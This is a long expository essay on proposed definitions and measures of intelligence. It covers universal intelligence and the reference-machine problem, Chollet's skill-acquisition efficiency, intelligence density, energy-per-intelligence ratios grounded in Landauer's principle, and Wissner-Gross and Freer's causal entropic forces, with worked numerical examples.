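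Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. But eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the score is "entirely subjective" without a natural choice of machine.

Their proofs concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that makes AIXI's first move, and gives full reward to an agent that makes any other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

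The same method can give a foolish agent a high score. Take an agent that never does anything, and an environment that behaves normally until an agent acts, then gives no more reward. If this environment has enough of the weight, the agent's score comes as close as we like to the highest possible. Leike and Hutter prove that a suitable choice of weights can do this for any agent that a computer could run.

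Leike and Hutter call these rigged machines unnatural. Their proofs rule out any general guarantee that two ordinary programming languages would agree about two real agents, but do not show that the languages would disagree much. Such a guarantee does exist for pure prediction, where a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors. An agent that acts can do much worse, because a false belief that exploring is disastrous may keep it from ever learning that the belief is wrong.

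Attempts to define a natural machine have failed so far. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from machine to machine, favoring those that are easy to simulate. Fixed long-run proportions of time spent at each machine would have shown which machines were most natural, but Müller found that no such proportions exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that can exchange programs with a standard machine through short translators, but someone would have to choose the standard machine. Also, one of the rigged machines needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, although translation in the other direction can take many more.

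Even if everyone agreed on which machine to use to measure simplicity, they could still disagree about whether success in simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition.

### Can the laws of physics serve as the reference machine?

Every real computer has to obey the laws of physics, which nobody chose. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. Özkural measures the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit a message, instead of counting the bits in the shortest program that produces it. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (Özkural, 2015) states that this choice of reference machine closes the loophole.

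The proposal does exclude some of the worst cases. On paper, we can invent a language in which one short command stands for an enormously complicated environment. But a physical device that carried out the command would have to contain all the necessary parts, which would take up space. Özkural uses this point to answer philosophers who object that any strange numbering of programs is as legitimate as any other.

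Özkural lists six physical measures of complexity as alternatives to volume, based on energy or on action, which is energy multiplied by time. Some count only what the device uses when it runs, and others also count what it takes to build it. These measures can disagree. Suppose the smallest device that can run the maze from the earlier example occupies 3 units of volume and the smallest for the card game occupies 5, but the maze needs at least 5 units of energy and the card game at least 3. Measuring by volume then favours agent A, while measuring by energy can favour agent B. The laws of physics determine the values under both measures, but not which measure to use.

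Even if everyone chose volume, they would still need a rule for turning it into a weight. In Özkural's formula, a device's weight falls exponentially with its volume V, in proportion to e^(−λV), where λ sets the rate. He calls 1 the unbiased value for λ but adds that a smaller one may be preferable for physical reasons. Suppose that only the smallest device for each environment counts, with a volume of 3 for the maze and 5 for the card game. If λ is 1, the maze has about 7.4 times the weight of the card game, and agent A wins by 0.041 to 0.026. If λ is 0.1, the maze has only 1.2 times the weight, and agent B wins by 0.84 to 0.65. The effect of setting λ to 1 also depends on the unit of volume, so that value is no more natural than the unit. Using Planck units, which Özkural favours and which physicists construct from constants of nature, is a further choice.

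Physics narrows the choice of reference machine but does not remove it. Someone also has to decide what counts as emitting a message; Özkural imagines a device that emits photons whose frequencies stand for letters. He admits that science has no complete description of computation at the lowest level of the universe, so nobody can yet specify the reference machine he proposes.

A separate problem, which Özkural (2017) points out in *Ultimate Intelligence Part III*, is that the reward term in Legg and Hutter's formula has no physical unit. He replaces it with a measure of how well a device predicts data, and defines intelligence as the capability to solve prediction problems. Nobody has to specify a reward under this definition, but the new measure is built from probabilities and program lengths, so it has no physical unit either. It also counts only accurate prediction as success.

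*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) takes a similar approach in a more abstract setting. It treats the agent as a computation running inside a larger one, its environment, and uses that environment as the reference machine. This is reasonable for comparing agents within one world, but agents in different worlds would have different reference machines.

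Bennett (2025), in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, argues that the trouble comes from assigning intelligence to software alone. A program does nothing until hardware runs it, and its success depends on that hardware and on its surroundings, including the people who judge the result. Bennett would describe body, environment and goals together, and treat whatever determines the laws of physics, which he assumes to be unknowable, as the interpreter. One system is then more adaptable than another if it can complete every task that the other can, plus at least one more. This comparison doesn't require weighting the tasks, but it can't rank two systems if each can complete a task that the other can't.

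### Efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's score measures an agent's success, regardless of how the agent achieved it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks success alone is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can make a system as skilled as they like at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and the system may still be useless at anything else. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

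The definition has three main ingredients, each of which Chollet measures as a share of the description length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. A slow learner that needs to receive the same information repeatedly accumulates more of it.
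- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part of the solution that is still missing after we take into account the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, though it is longer. A simple summary of past experience can therefore leave out the information that a new situation requires.

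For each task, the score is roughly

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

averaged over the tasks and over the possible courses of training. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a game, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.2 for both. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The second needs experience of 1.0, so its ratio is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The first is the more efficient learner, even though both now play equally well.

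To use the formula, someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much each one is worth, and set the level of skill that counts as solving it. Chollet calls the values and skill thresholds subjective. These choices can change which program ranks higher. For example, program A might have ratios of 1.2 and 0.3 on two tasks, while program B has 0.5 and 0.8. A ranks higher if the tasks are worth the same, but B ranks higher if the second task is worth twice as much as the first.

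Chollet thinks that a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a stated range of tasks. He argues that we can only meaningfully assess the range relevant to people, so a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), therefore aims to assume only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as that objects persist and that small numbers can be added. He explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter's search for a single absolute scale, and does not present his own definition as the only true one.

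The formula also depends on a reference machine. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that this dependence can be extreme, because Chollet divides one description length by another. Suppose the missing part of a solution takes 1 bit to describe and the whole solution takes 100. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.01. In a wasteful language that adds a million bits to every description, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty rises to almost 1. The theorem about translators limits how much each length can change, but not how much their ratio can change.

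Gurevich accepts that researchers could in principle agree on one language with as little built-in information as possible. But they still couldn't compute the lengths, or even estimate them to within a known margin, in every case. He concludes that Chollet uses the mathematics mainly as inspiration, and that the idea of intelligence as efficient learning does not depend on it. Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition. Valiant wanted to know which real-world phenomenon the model describes, since the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad for any model to match well.

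### Intelligence density

The newest of these definitions does not require a reward or a period of learning. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares how much a system can produce with how much it takes to specify the system:

intelligence density = log₂ N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is its description length in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help describe the other. A river has a density of about zero, because water flows in almost the same way when the slope is slightly steeper.

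Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of all products of the digits 1 to 9 has 81 entries of about 7 bits each, or 567 bits. Its density is log₂ 81 / 567, or about 0.011. Adding about 100 bits for the rules of long multiplication gives a 667-bit program that can multiply numbers of any length. Its density is about 0.1 for pairs of 10-digit numbers and about 1 for pairs of 100-digit numbers. The density keeps rising because N grows while C stays the same. A table would need a new entry for every new product, so its density would fall towards zero.

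Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain does, and that it merely memorises if its description has to grow along with its outputs. The definition depends more on how density grows than on its value at any one point, which can be misleading. An XOR gate, a simple electronic component with two possible outputs and a description of about 4 bits, has a density of 0.25, which is higher than a human brain's on a fixed task.

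We can calculate this measure with pencil and paper for simple systems, but the count of outputs is less clear than it seems. The 81 products in the table include only 36 different numbers (7 × 8 and 8 × 7 are both 56, for example), so on a strict count the density is about 0.009. The multiplication program's density still grows without limit on this count. A more serious difficulty is that independence comes in degrees, as Choi acknowledges. All the products of long numbers come from the same hundred or so basic facts and rules, and if we give partial credit for partly independent outputs, the program's density levels off. It still differs from a table, whose density falls to zero, but the criterion for "knowing" no longer works in its original form.

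Someone also has to decide which of a system's limits to ignore. Choi holds that an electronic circuit that adds numbers up to a fixed length does not know addition, because longer numbers require a bigger circuit. A language model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, but Choi treats that limit as an engineering constraint and concludes that the model does know its domain. If we treated both limits the same way, the circuit and the model might fall into the same category.

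We must also choose the domain and the level of description. A brain's C depends on whether we count its neurons, synapses or atoms. Choi compares this to temperature, which physicists define for a chosen set of motions in a system. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the different kinds of motion in a body at thermal equilibrium all have the same temperature, while nothing similar makes the densities for neurons and atoms agree.

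Finally, the formula does not measure whether the outputs are correct. A multiplication program with a faulty rule for carrying digits could have the same density as one that works. Choi calls such a system a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser, and argues that leaving out correctness makes the measure independent of any observer. He also argues that density would rank organisms in the same order as Legg and Hutter's score, but only if the organisms have equal description lengths, share one fixed environment, and natural selection has already eliminated those that respond wrongly.

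### Do these definitions pass the four tests?

The mathematical definitions apply to almost any substrate and need no reference population, but they do poorly on the other two tests.

| Definition | Physical quantities | Any substrate | Zero and unit | No reference population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Özkural | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chollet | No | Yes, if the system learns | No | Yes |
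| Choi | No | Yes | Only after other choices | Yes |

The formulas improve on IQ because none of them uses other people's scores. Chollet applies his to tasks chosen for their relevance to people, but it would still give a system the same score if everyone else became better at those tasks.

A low score on Legg and Hutter's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, can reflect an unusual goal instead of a lack of ability. No agent can score exactly 0, because some environments give the full reward whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the reference machine so that an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. The lowest scores then go to agents that are very good at avoiding reward. The lowest-scoring agent is as capable as AIXI but tries to get as little reward as possible.

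Choi's density has a meaningful zero, for a system that can produce only one output, but ratios between densities are less reliable. Storing each of a neural network's parameters in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles its density, so one system can have twice the density of another just because someone counted its bits differently.

The requirement to use physical quantities is the hardest for all these definitions to meet. A program has the same description length on a phone as on a supercomputer, although the two use very different amounts of energy to run it. Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource use out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. In their view, resource use belongs in a measure of efficiency, which is important but separate from intelligence.

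## Can intelligence be measured as work or information per unit of energy?

Unlike Legg and Hutter, some researchers begin with energy, because every thinking system has to use some and a joule is the same for a brain as for a computer chip. They divide something a system achieves by the energy it consumes or the information it destroys. The two are connected because destroying information always uses energy.

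### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. For one bit, the minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The formula is easiest to derive for a box containing a single gas molecule, with a partition down the middle. The molecule stands for 0 when it is in the left half and 1 when it is in the right half. To erase the bit, we must make the molecule end up on the left wherever it started. We can take out the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. Halving the volume of a one-molecule gas at constant temperature takes kT ln 2 of work, and this energy leaves the box as heat. Other ways of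 storing a bit require the same minimum work, because erasure always turns two possible states into one.

Erasing a bit takes energy, but *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) emphasises that keeping one in a stable memory ideally takes none. Calculation doesn't have to use energy either. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) recounts that the physicist Charles Bennett showed how a computer could in principle run reversibly, without destroying any information. Ordinary computers destroy information constantly. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. It outputs 0 for the other three pairs of inputs, so nobody can work out the inputs from a 0.

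Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at that temperature, and slightly fewer at body temperature. This limit depends only on power and temperature, so a 20-watt heating pad at the same temperature has the same one. To measure intelligence, we also need to know what the system achieves.

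Real systems operate far below Landauer's limit of 3.48 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule as typical of AI hardware in 2026, and estimates that the brain is about 30 to 3,000 times more efficient. We can't compare these figures exactly with the limit, because one arithmetic operation involves many erasures. The estimate for the brain also depends on what we count as an operation in a neuron.

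### Work per nat

Fagan defines intelligence as the work that a system gets done for each unit of information it irreversibly processes:

χ = W / I

W is in joules and I is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), so χ is in joules per nat. A system can score highly by doing a lot of work or by destroying little information in the process.

Work, W, is defined unusually here as the usable energy that dissipates in the surroundings because of what the system does, as when friction turns motion into heat. To calculate it, we compare what actually happens with a passive baseline, a history that starts from the same conditions but in which the system exerts no influence on its surroundings. We subtract the energy that dissipates in the baseline from the energy that dissipates in the actual history, so a landslide that would have happened anyway adds nothing to W. For a particular task, Fagan then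 counts only the part of W that serves a goal, and someone outside the system has to specify that goal.

I measures how easily we could tell whether a film of the system's internal states as it works was running forwards or backwards. If we couldn't tell, I would be zero. Formally, I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the forward histories and those of the reversed ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Erasing a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Moving a memory from one part of the system to another, without losing any of it, adds nothing.

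Suppose a warehouse robot pushes a crate across a rough floor, and friction turns 2,000 joules into heat. A conveyor belt nearby dissipates another 500 joules in the same time, and would have done so without the robot. The total is 2,500 joules with the robot and 500 in the baseline, so W is 2,000. If the robot's controller irreversibly processes 10¹² nats, then

χ = 2,000 / 10¹² = 2 × 10⁻⁹ joules per nat

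A robot that did the same job with 10¹¹ nats would have ten times the intelligence.

The result depends heavily on how finely we describe the controller. The figure of 10¹² nats comes from counting the bits that its logic erases. But the chip may give off 100 joules of heat as it erases them, and at 300 K that heat carries away 100 / kT nats, or about 2.4 × 10²². If we describe the chip in enough detail to include all of these, χ falls to about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per nat, some 24 billion times lower. Fagan accepts that χ is relative to the choice of coarse-graining, which means grouping microscopic states and ignoring the differences within each group.

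The measure is undefined for a fully reversible system, because its I is zero and we can't divide by zero. Fagan argues that such a system couldn't have a lasting, one-way effect on its surroundings anyway. But engineers could run the robot's program on nearly reversible hardware that was still fast enough. The robot would push the crate exactly as before, while its measured intelligence would rise without limit as the hardware got closer to full reversibility.

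The definition of W has another strange consequence. Suppose the robot lifts the crate onto a shelf instead. The raised crate stores the energy that the robot supplies, and could release it by falling. Fagan's formula subtracts any such gain:

W = energy that the system supplies − increase in usable energy stored in the surroundings, relative to the baseline

If the robot supplies 150 joules and the crate stores all 150, W is zero. A robot that scraped the crate against the wall on the way up would score higher. Taken literally, the formula measures how much energy a system dissipates and does not count the energy stored.

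### Is a switch that releases a dam intelligent?

Fagan notes that flipping a single bit can set off a large automatic action. An extreme case is a switch that opens the gates of a dam. Suppose the reservoir holds a million cubic metres of water, which falls 50 metres on average. The water has a mass of 10⁹ kilograms, so its fall releases 10⁹ × 9.81 × 50 joules, or about 4.9 × 10¹¹. In the passive baseline the gates stay shut and the water stays where it is, so the switch gets credit for all of this energy. If the switch erases one bit, or 0.693 nats, then

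χ = 4.9 × 10¹¹ / 0.693 ≈ 7 × 10¹¹ joules per nat

This is more than 10²⁰ times the robot's value. Doubling the water would double the switch's intelligence without changing the switch.

Most people would call this leverage, not intelligence. The switch gets the same score whether an engineer presses it after studying the weather forecast or a falling branch hits it. The definition still passes all four tests for being physical, except that it gives no value for fully reversible systems. Mass passes the tests too, and passing them doesn't make either one a measure of intelligence.

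We could try to avoid this result by widening the system boundary to include the engineer as well as the switch. I then includes whatever the engineer's brain irreversibly processes. An hour of thought at 20 watts could amount to as much as 1.7 × 10²⁵ nats, which would bring χ down to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per nat. Moving the boundary can therefore change the result by a factor of more than 10²⁵.

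Fagan proposes a rule for choosing the boundary. The surroundings may affect the inside of the system only through the boundary. Among boundaries that meet this condition, the best one maximizes both χ and a companion measure based on the information the system preserves. This rule seems to make the problem worse, because the switch alone has a far higher χ than the switch and the engineer together.

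We could instead count only the energy that the system supplies. The switch would then score almost nothing, but so would a ship's captain who gives an order. People often show intelligence by finding a small action that has a large effect, so a measure that ignored such effects would leave out much of their intelligence.

A more promising approach would require good choices in many different situations, such as opening the gates before a flood and keeping them shut in a drought. A simple switch would fail this test. But the test is behavioural, and much closer to Legg and Hutter's definition than to a ratio of work to information.

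### Learning and control per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi propose two ratios, both in bits per joule, that count information gained instead of work done. They intend the ratios as a reproducible way to report efficiency.

One ratio is for learning. It divides the structure that a system has learned about its environment, which they call epiplexity, by the energy consumed:

η = new bits of information about the environment / joules consumed

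Suppose a maze has eight equally likely layouts, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A robot that uses 60 joules exploring the maze to work out its layout gains 3/60 = 0.05 bits per joule. But this figure depends on the tester's list of possible layouts. If the list had 1,024 layouts, identifying the same maze with the same 60 joules would count as 10 bits, or about 0.17 bits per joule. This is why Takahashi and Hayashi call their numbers relative to a benchmark, which includes the list of possible environments, and ask testers to keep that list fixed when they compare systems.

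The ratio for control divides empowerment by energy used. Empowerment is the most information that a system's actions could transmit to its own sensors within a set time. A robot that can reliably reach any of 16 distinguishable squares within ten seconds has an empowerment of log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If each journey takes 8 joules, the ratio is 0.5 bits per joule. If the robot's sensor could distinguish only the four quarters of the room, its empowerment would be 2 bits and the ratio would be 0.25 bits per joule.

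Empowerment measures what a system could do, regardless of how well it chooses its actions. A robot that keeps driving into walls has the same empowerment as one with an identical body that delivers parcels. Takahashi and Hayashi accept this, and treat empowerment as a property of the body and its surroundings instead of a score for the controller. They also grant that learned structure doesn't guarantee success, since a robot could know the maze perfectly and never leave it.

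For language models, nobody has a complete list of the possible environments, so Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how well a model compresses text. A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits to encode it. As an example, they compare two Pythia models trained on the same data. The model with 410 million parameters needs 3.44 bits for each token (a word or part of a word) of a test text, and the model with a billion parameters needs 2.98. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 450 million bits. They estimate that training it took 4.4 billion joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

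This figure depends on the chosen length of the test text, which is not a property of the models. If the text had ten billion tokens, the saving would be ten times as large, and the same two models would give 1 bit per joule.

### Power divided by a test score

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, combines a physical quantity with a behavioural one:

Φ = P / S

P is the system's power in watts. S is a weighted sum of the system's scores on a list of tasks, with each score between 0 and 1. This sum is a practical version of Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments. A lower Φ is better because it means the system uses less power per unit of score.

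Suppose the tasks are planning and translation, each with a weight of 0.5. A 100-watt system that scores 0.9 on planning and 0.3 on translation has an S of 0.6 and a Φ of 167 watts. If the weights were 0.8 for planning and 0.2 for translation, S would be 0.78 and Φ would be 128 watts. Φ therefore depends on someone's choice of tasks and weights as well as on the measured power.

Perrier also uses Landauer's principle to derive a minimum for Φ. This requires a link between the test score and erasures, so Perrier assumes that S is at most a constant, α, times the number of irreversible operations. The minimum is then

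Φ ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (α × τ)

where F is the hardware's overhead, the number of times its energy use exceeds the ideal, and τ is the duration of the test. Perrier justifies the assumption by arguing that an intelligent system must plan, and that planning involves merging possible histories and overwriting memories, which destroys information.

Charles Bennett's result weakens this argument. A reversible computer could in principle work through the same plans, copy out the answer, and run backwards to clear its memory with very little erasure. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally the assumed link between intelligence and irreversibility holds.

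Φ also uses power rather than energy, so a system can get a better Φ by running more slowly. Suppose two systems each use 1,000 joules on the same test and get the same score, but one takes 10 seconds and the other takes 100. The slower system runs at 10 watts instead of 100, so its Φ is ten times better, unless the tester averages the power of both over the same period.

Measurements of real models show how much this choice can matter. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, gave about a million questions and requests to more than 20 language models that can run on local computers. They divided accuracy by power, inverting Perrier's ratio so that higher is better. From 2023 to 2025, the success rate of the best local model rose from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, but accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, because newer chips also finish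 sooner.

Accuracy in these figures is partly measured against another system. In everyday chat, an answer counted as correct if a judging model rated it at least as good as a much larger model's answer. A better comparison model could therefore lower a system's "intelligence per watt" without any change to the system.

### Which energy counts?

All these ratios depend on what we include in the system. Takahashi and Hayashi begin with an energy balance:

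energy consumed = heat given off + change in internal energy + work done on the surroundings + energy stored for later

A robot that draws 100 joules might give off 70 as heat, use 20 to do work on a crate and store 10 in a spring. Landauer's principle applies only to the heat. If the robot has learned 7 bits, it has learned 0.1 bits per joule of heat but 0.07 bits per joule consumed.

Under suitable assumptions, Takahashi and Hayashi prove that learning obeys Landauer's limit. A system that keeps reusing the same memory can learn at most one bit for every kT ln 2 of heat, which is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at 300 K. They also prove that the limit fails if we give the system fresh memory and don't count the cost of preparing it. The proof uses a simple way of copying information:

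1. A blank memory enters the system, with every bit at 0.
2. The system combines each bit of the memory with a matching bit of the environment, using an operation called XOR. The result is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Because the memory bit is 0, the result always equals the environment's bit.
3. The memory now holds a copy of the environment's bits, and the system has erased nothing. Repeating the operation would turn the memory back to zeros, so the copying is reversible. If it goes slowly enough, the heat can be as small as we like.

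The number of bits per joule can therefore be as high as we like if we leave out the energy needed to set the blank memory's bits to 0. That takes at least kT ln 2 per bit, and once we count it, the limit holds again. The copying would also have to be extremely slow, so Takahashi and Hayashi recommend reporting bits per second as well as bits per joule.

Training a model raises a similar question, because it happens before anyone tests the model. In *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, Perrier (2026) counts the energy for training separately from the energy for running the system, and derives the minimum amount of use needed for training to save energy overall. For example, if training takes a billion joules and then saves 10 joules per task, the savings equal the training energy after 100 million tasks. The possible saving depends on how much the system has learned about that type of task.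 In an idealised model of search, Perrier proves that 10 bits of such information can reduce the number of irreversible operations by a factor of at most about 1,024 (2¹⁰), apart from a constant.

Comparisons with people require the same decision. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ joules in its first twenty years. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training the larger Pythia model took 7.3 × 10⁹ joules, a little over half as much. If we include this energy, we must also decide whether to count the rest of the person's body and how to divide a model's training energy among all its copies.

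Even for a single model, energy use varies with how the model is run. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that cloud hardware achieved 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it processed 64 requests together as when it processed them one at a time. If accuracy per joule measured intelligence, the same model would be much more intelligent when its requests were processed together.

### Efficiency and ability

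Even if everyone agreed on the boundary, an efficient system could still be weak. Suppose a 200-watt system scores 0.8 on Perrier's list of tasks and a 20-watt system scores 0.2. Their values of Φ are 250 watts and 100 watts, so the 20-watt system ranks higher even though it does badly on most of the tasks. Running ten copies of it wouldn't necessarily help, because all ten might fail at the same tasks.

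The ranking can also go wrong within a single model. Language models often do better on hard problems when they write out more reasoning before they answer. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, took published results for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on problems from a mathematics competition, and estimated the energy with a formula instead of a meter:

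| Tokens written per problem | Accuracy | Energy per problem | Accuracy per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 89 J | 33.7 |
| 4,063 | 14% | 299 J | 46.8 |
| 6,978 | 27% | 817 J | 33.1 |
| 9,510 | 38% | 1,472 J | 25.8 |
| 11,896 | 46% | 2,265 J | 20.3 |

The last column, which Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues call "Intelligence per Joule", is highest when the model gets only 14 per cent of the problems right. With more reasoning, the model solves more than three times as many, but its intelligence per joule falls by more than half. Longer answers use more energy per token on average, as well as more tokens, because the model has to take all the earlier tokens into account each time it writes a new one.

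Defenders of these ratios can reply that ability and efficiency are separate properties, like a car's top speed and fuel consumption, and needn't be combined into one number. This reply works for Takahashi and Hayashi, who only set out to measure efficiency, but less well for Fagan, who defines intelligence itself as an efficiency and says that the definition does not directly measure success at tasks.

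Yang and Armour (2026) took the two-axis approach in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. They ran 86 publicly available models on seven benchmarks and metered the energy the processors used. They kept scores and energy separate because a ratio of the two can favour systems that use little energy but score poorly. Their measurements exclude cooling and the rest of the computer. For comparison, they cite Google's finding that its total energy for serving AI models is about 1.7 times what the active processors use.

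If score and energy use are reported separately, we can rank some pairs of systems without deciding how many joules a point is worth. One system clearly beats another if it is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Yang and Armour's main comparison covered 82 configurations, each a model with particular settings, and they found that all but 21 were beaten in this way by another configuration. For example, Granite-4.2-30b scored 77.6 when it wrote out its reasoning, while Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 79.5 without doing so. Granite used about 27 times as much energy.

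We often have to make that decision, because one configuration scores higher and the other uses less energy. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs in which the same model ran with and without written reasoning. Reasoning multiplied the energy by about 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points, although eight of the 44 scored lower with it. Whether 4.5 points are worth almost four times the energy depends on the model's intended use.

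Using two axes therefore answers the objection about weak systems that use little energy, but leaves ability without a physical measure. The energy axis is in joules, and Yang and Armour found that the energy ranking of configurations was almost the same on four hardware platforms. The ability axis is still a benchmark score, which depends on the testers' rules as well as the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last of four models on a mathematics test when they limited answers to about 32,000 tokens, but first when they raised the limit to about 128,000.

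## Can physics supply the goal that a measure of intelligence needs?

Whether a decision is intelligent depends on its goal. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker points out that the same basketball strategy is intelligent for a team trying to win and stupid for a team trying to throw the game. Whether it is smart can also depend on whether the game is played under professional or college rules. Pinker concludes that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself, that it has to come from outside the system, and that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

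If Pinker is right, intelligence, unlike mass or temperature, has a value only relative to a goal. A physical definition of intelligence must therefore either derive that goal from physics or add it as a separate assumption.

In the energy-based measures, a person supplies the goal by deciding which work counts (Fagan), which tasks count (Perrier), or which environments are possible (Takahashi and Hayashi). Empowerment comes closest to doing without a goal, so it can't distinguish a useful robot from a useless one.

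Other researchers have looked for a goal that physics could supply to every system. The two main candidates are keeping options open and staying in existence. Both help a system achieve almost any other goal, and both can be described in terms of entropy.

### Keeping options open

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) starts from entropic forces, such as the pull of a stretched rubber band. The band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can tangle in far more ways than they can lie straight, so random jostling tends to tangle them again. Entropy measures how many arrangements are possible and how evenly the probability is spread over them. The strength of an entropic force is the temperature times the slope of the entropy.

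Wissner-Gross, a physicist, and Freer, a mathematician, apply the same idea to possible futures. The causal path entropy of a state X is

S(X, τ) = −k × Σ p(path) × ln p(path)

where the sum runs over every path that the system could take from X during the next τ seconds. (For continuous motion the sum becomes an integral.) The causal entropic force is then

F = T_c × slope of S at the present state

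so it pushes the system towards states from which its future is more varied.

A corridor of five squares shows the effect. Each second, a walker steps left or right at random, except on the end squares, where only one step is possible. If τ is two seconds, the middle square has four equally likely paths, which is 2 bits of entropy. The squares beside it have 1.5 bits and the end squares have 1 bit, so the force pushes the walker to the middle. If τ is one second, the three inner squares all have 1 bit, so the force stops as soon as the walker leaves an end square.

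The force has two free parameters, the horizon τ and the "causal path temperature" T_c, which sets the strength of the force. Physics fixes neither of them. Wissner-Gross and Freer report that interesting behaviour appeared only when both were large enough. For a cart to balance a pole, for example, τ had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle, and the energy associated with T_c had to exceed the energy needed to lift the pole. The experimenter also chooses which parts of the system the force acts on.

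Wissner-Gross and Freer ran four simulations. In the simplest, the force pushed a particle to the centre of a box, the place farthest from the walls. In the second, the force acted on a cart with a hanging pole. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, where it can easily reach any other angle.

The other two simulations resembled intelligence tests for animals. In one, a large disc stood for an animal, and a small disc sat in a tube too narrow for the large one. The large disc freed the small disc by knocking another small disc into the tube, much as a crow might use a stick to get at food. In the other simulation, two discs in separate compartments could each push on one end of a string to bring an object within reach, which worked well only if they pushed together. The force acted on each disc independently, but the discs lined up and pushed at the same time.

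Nobody had given the simulated systems the goal of balancing a pole or retrieving an object. So Wissner-Gross said in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) that the software "self-determines what its own objective is", and called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence". In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, he argued that scientists should stop treating intelligence as a static property and study it as a process that maximises future freedom of action.

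### Is the causal entropic force real?

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised these claims in the New Yorker. According to the science writer Philip Ball, one of their objections was that the physics is "made up". Real particles don't look ahead and steer towards varied futures. Davis told Ball that psychologists and AI researchers judge a theory by how much it can explain or compute, and care little whether it fits in one short equation.

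In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) partly defends the work. Physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed a different law, and he thinks this is a good way to find out which features of a law matter. He found the paper sober, unlike a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, which claimed its software could trade stocks and reproduce complex human behaviour. Ball saw little evidence for these claims and concluded that the work was "an interesting bit of exploratory physics".

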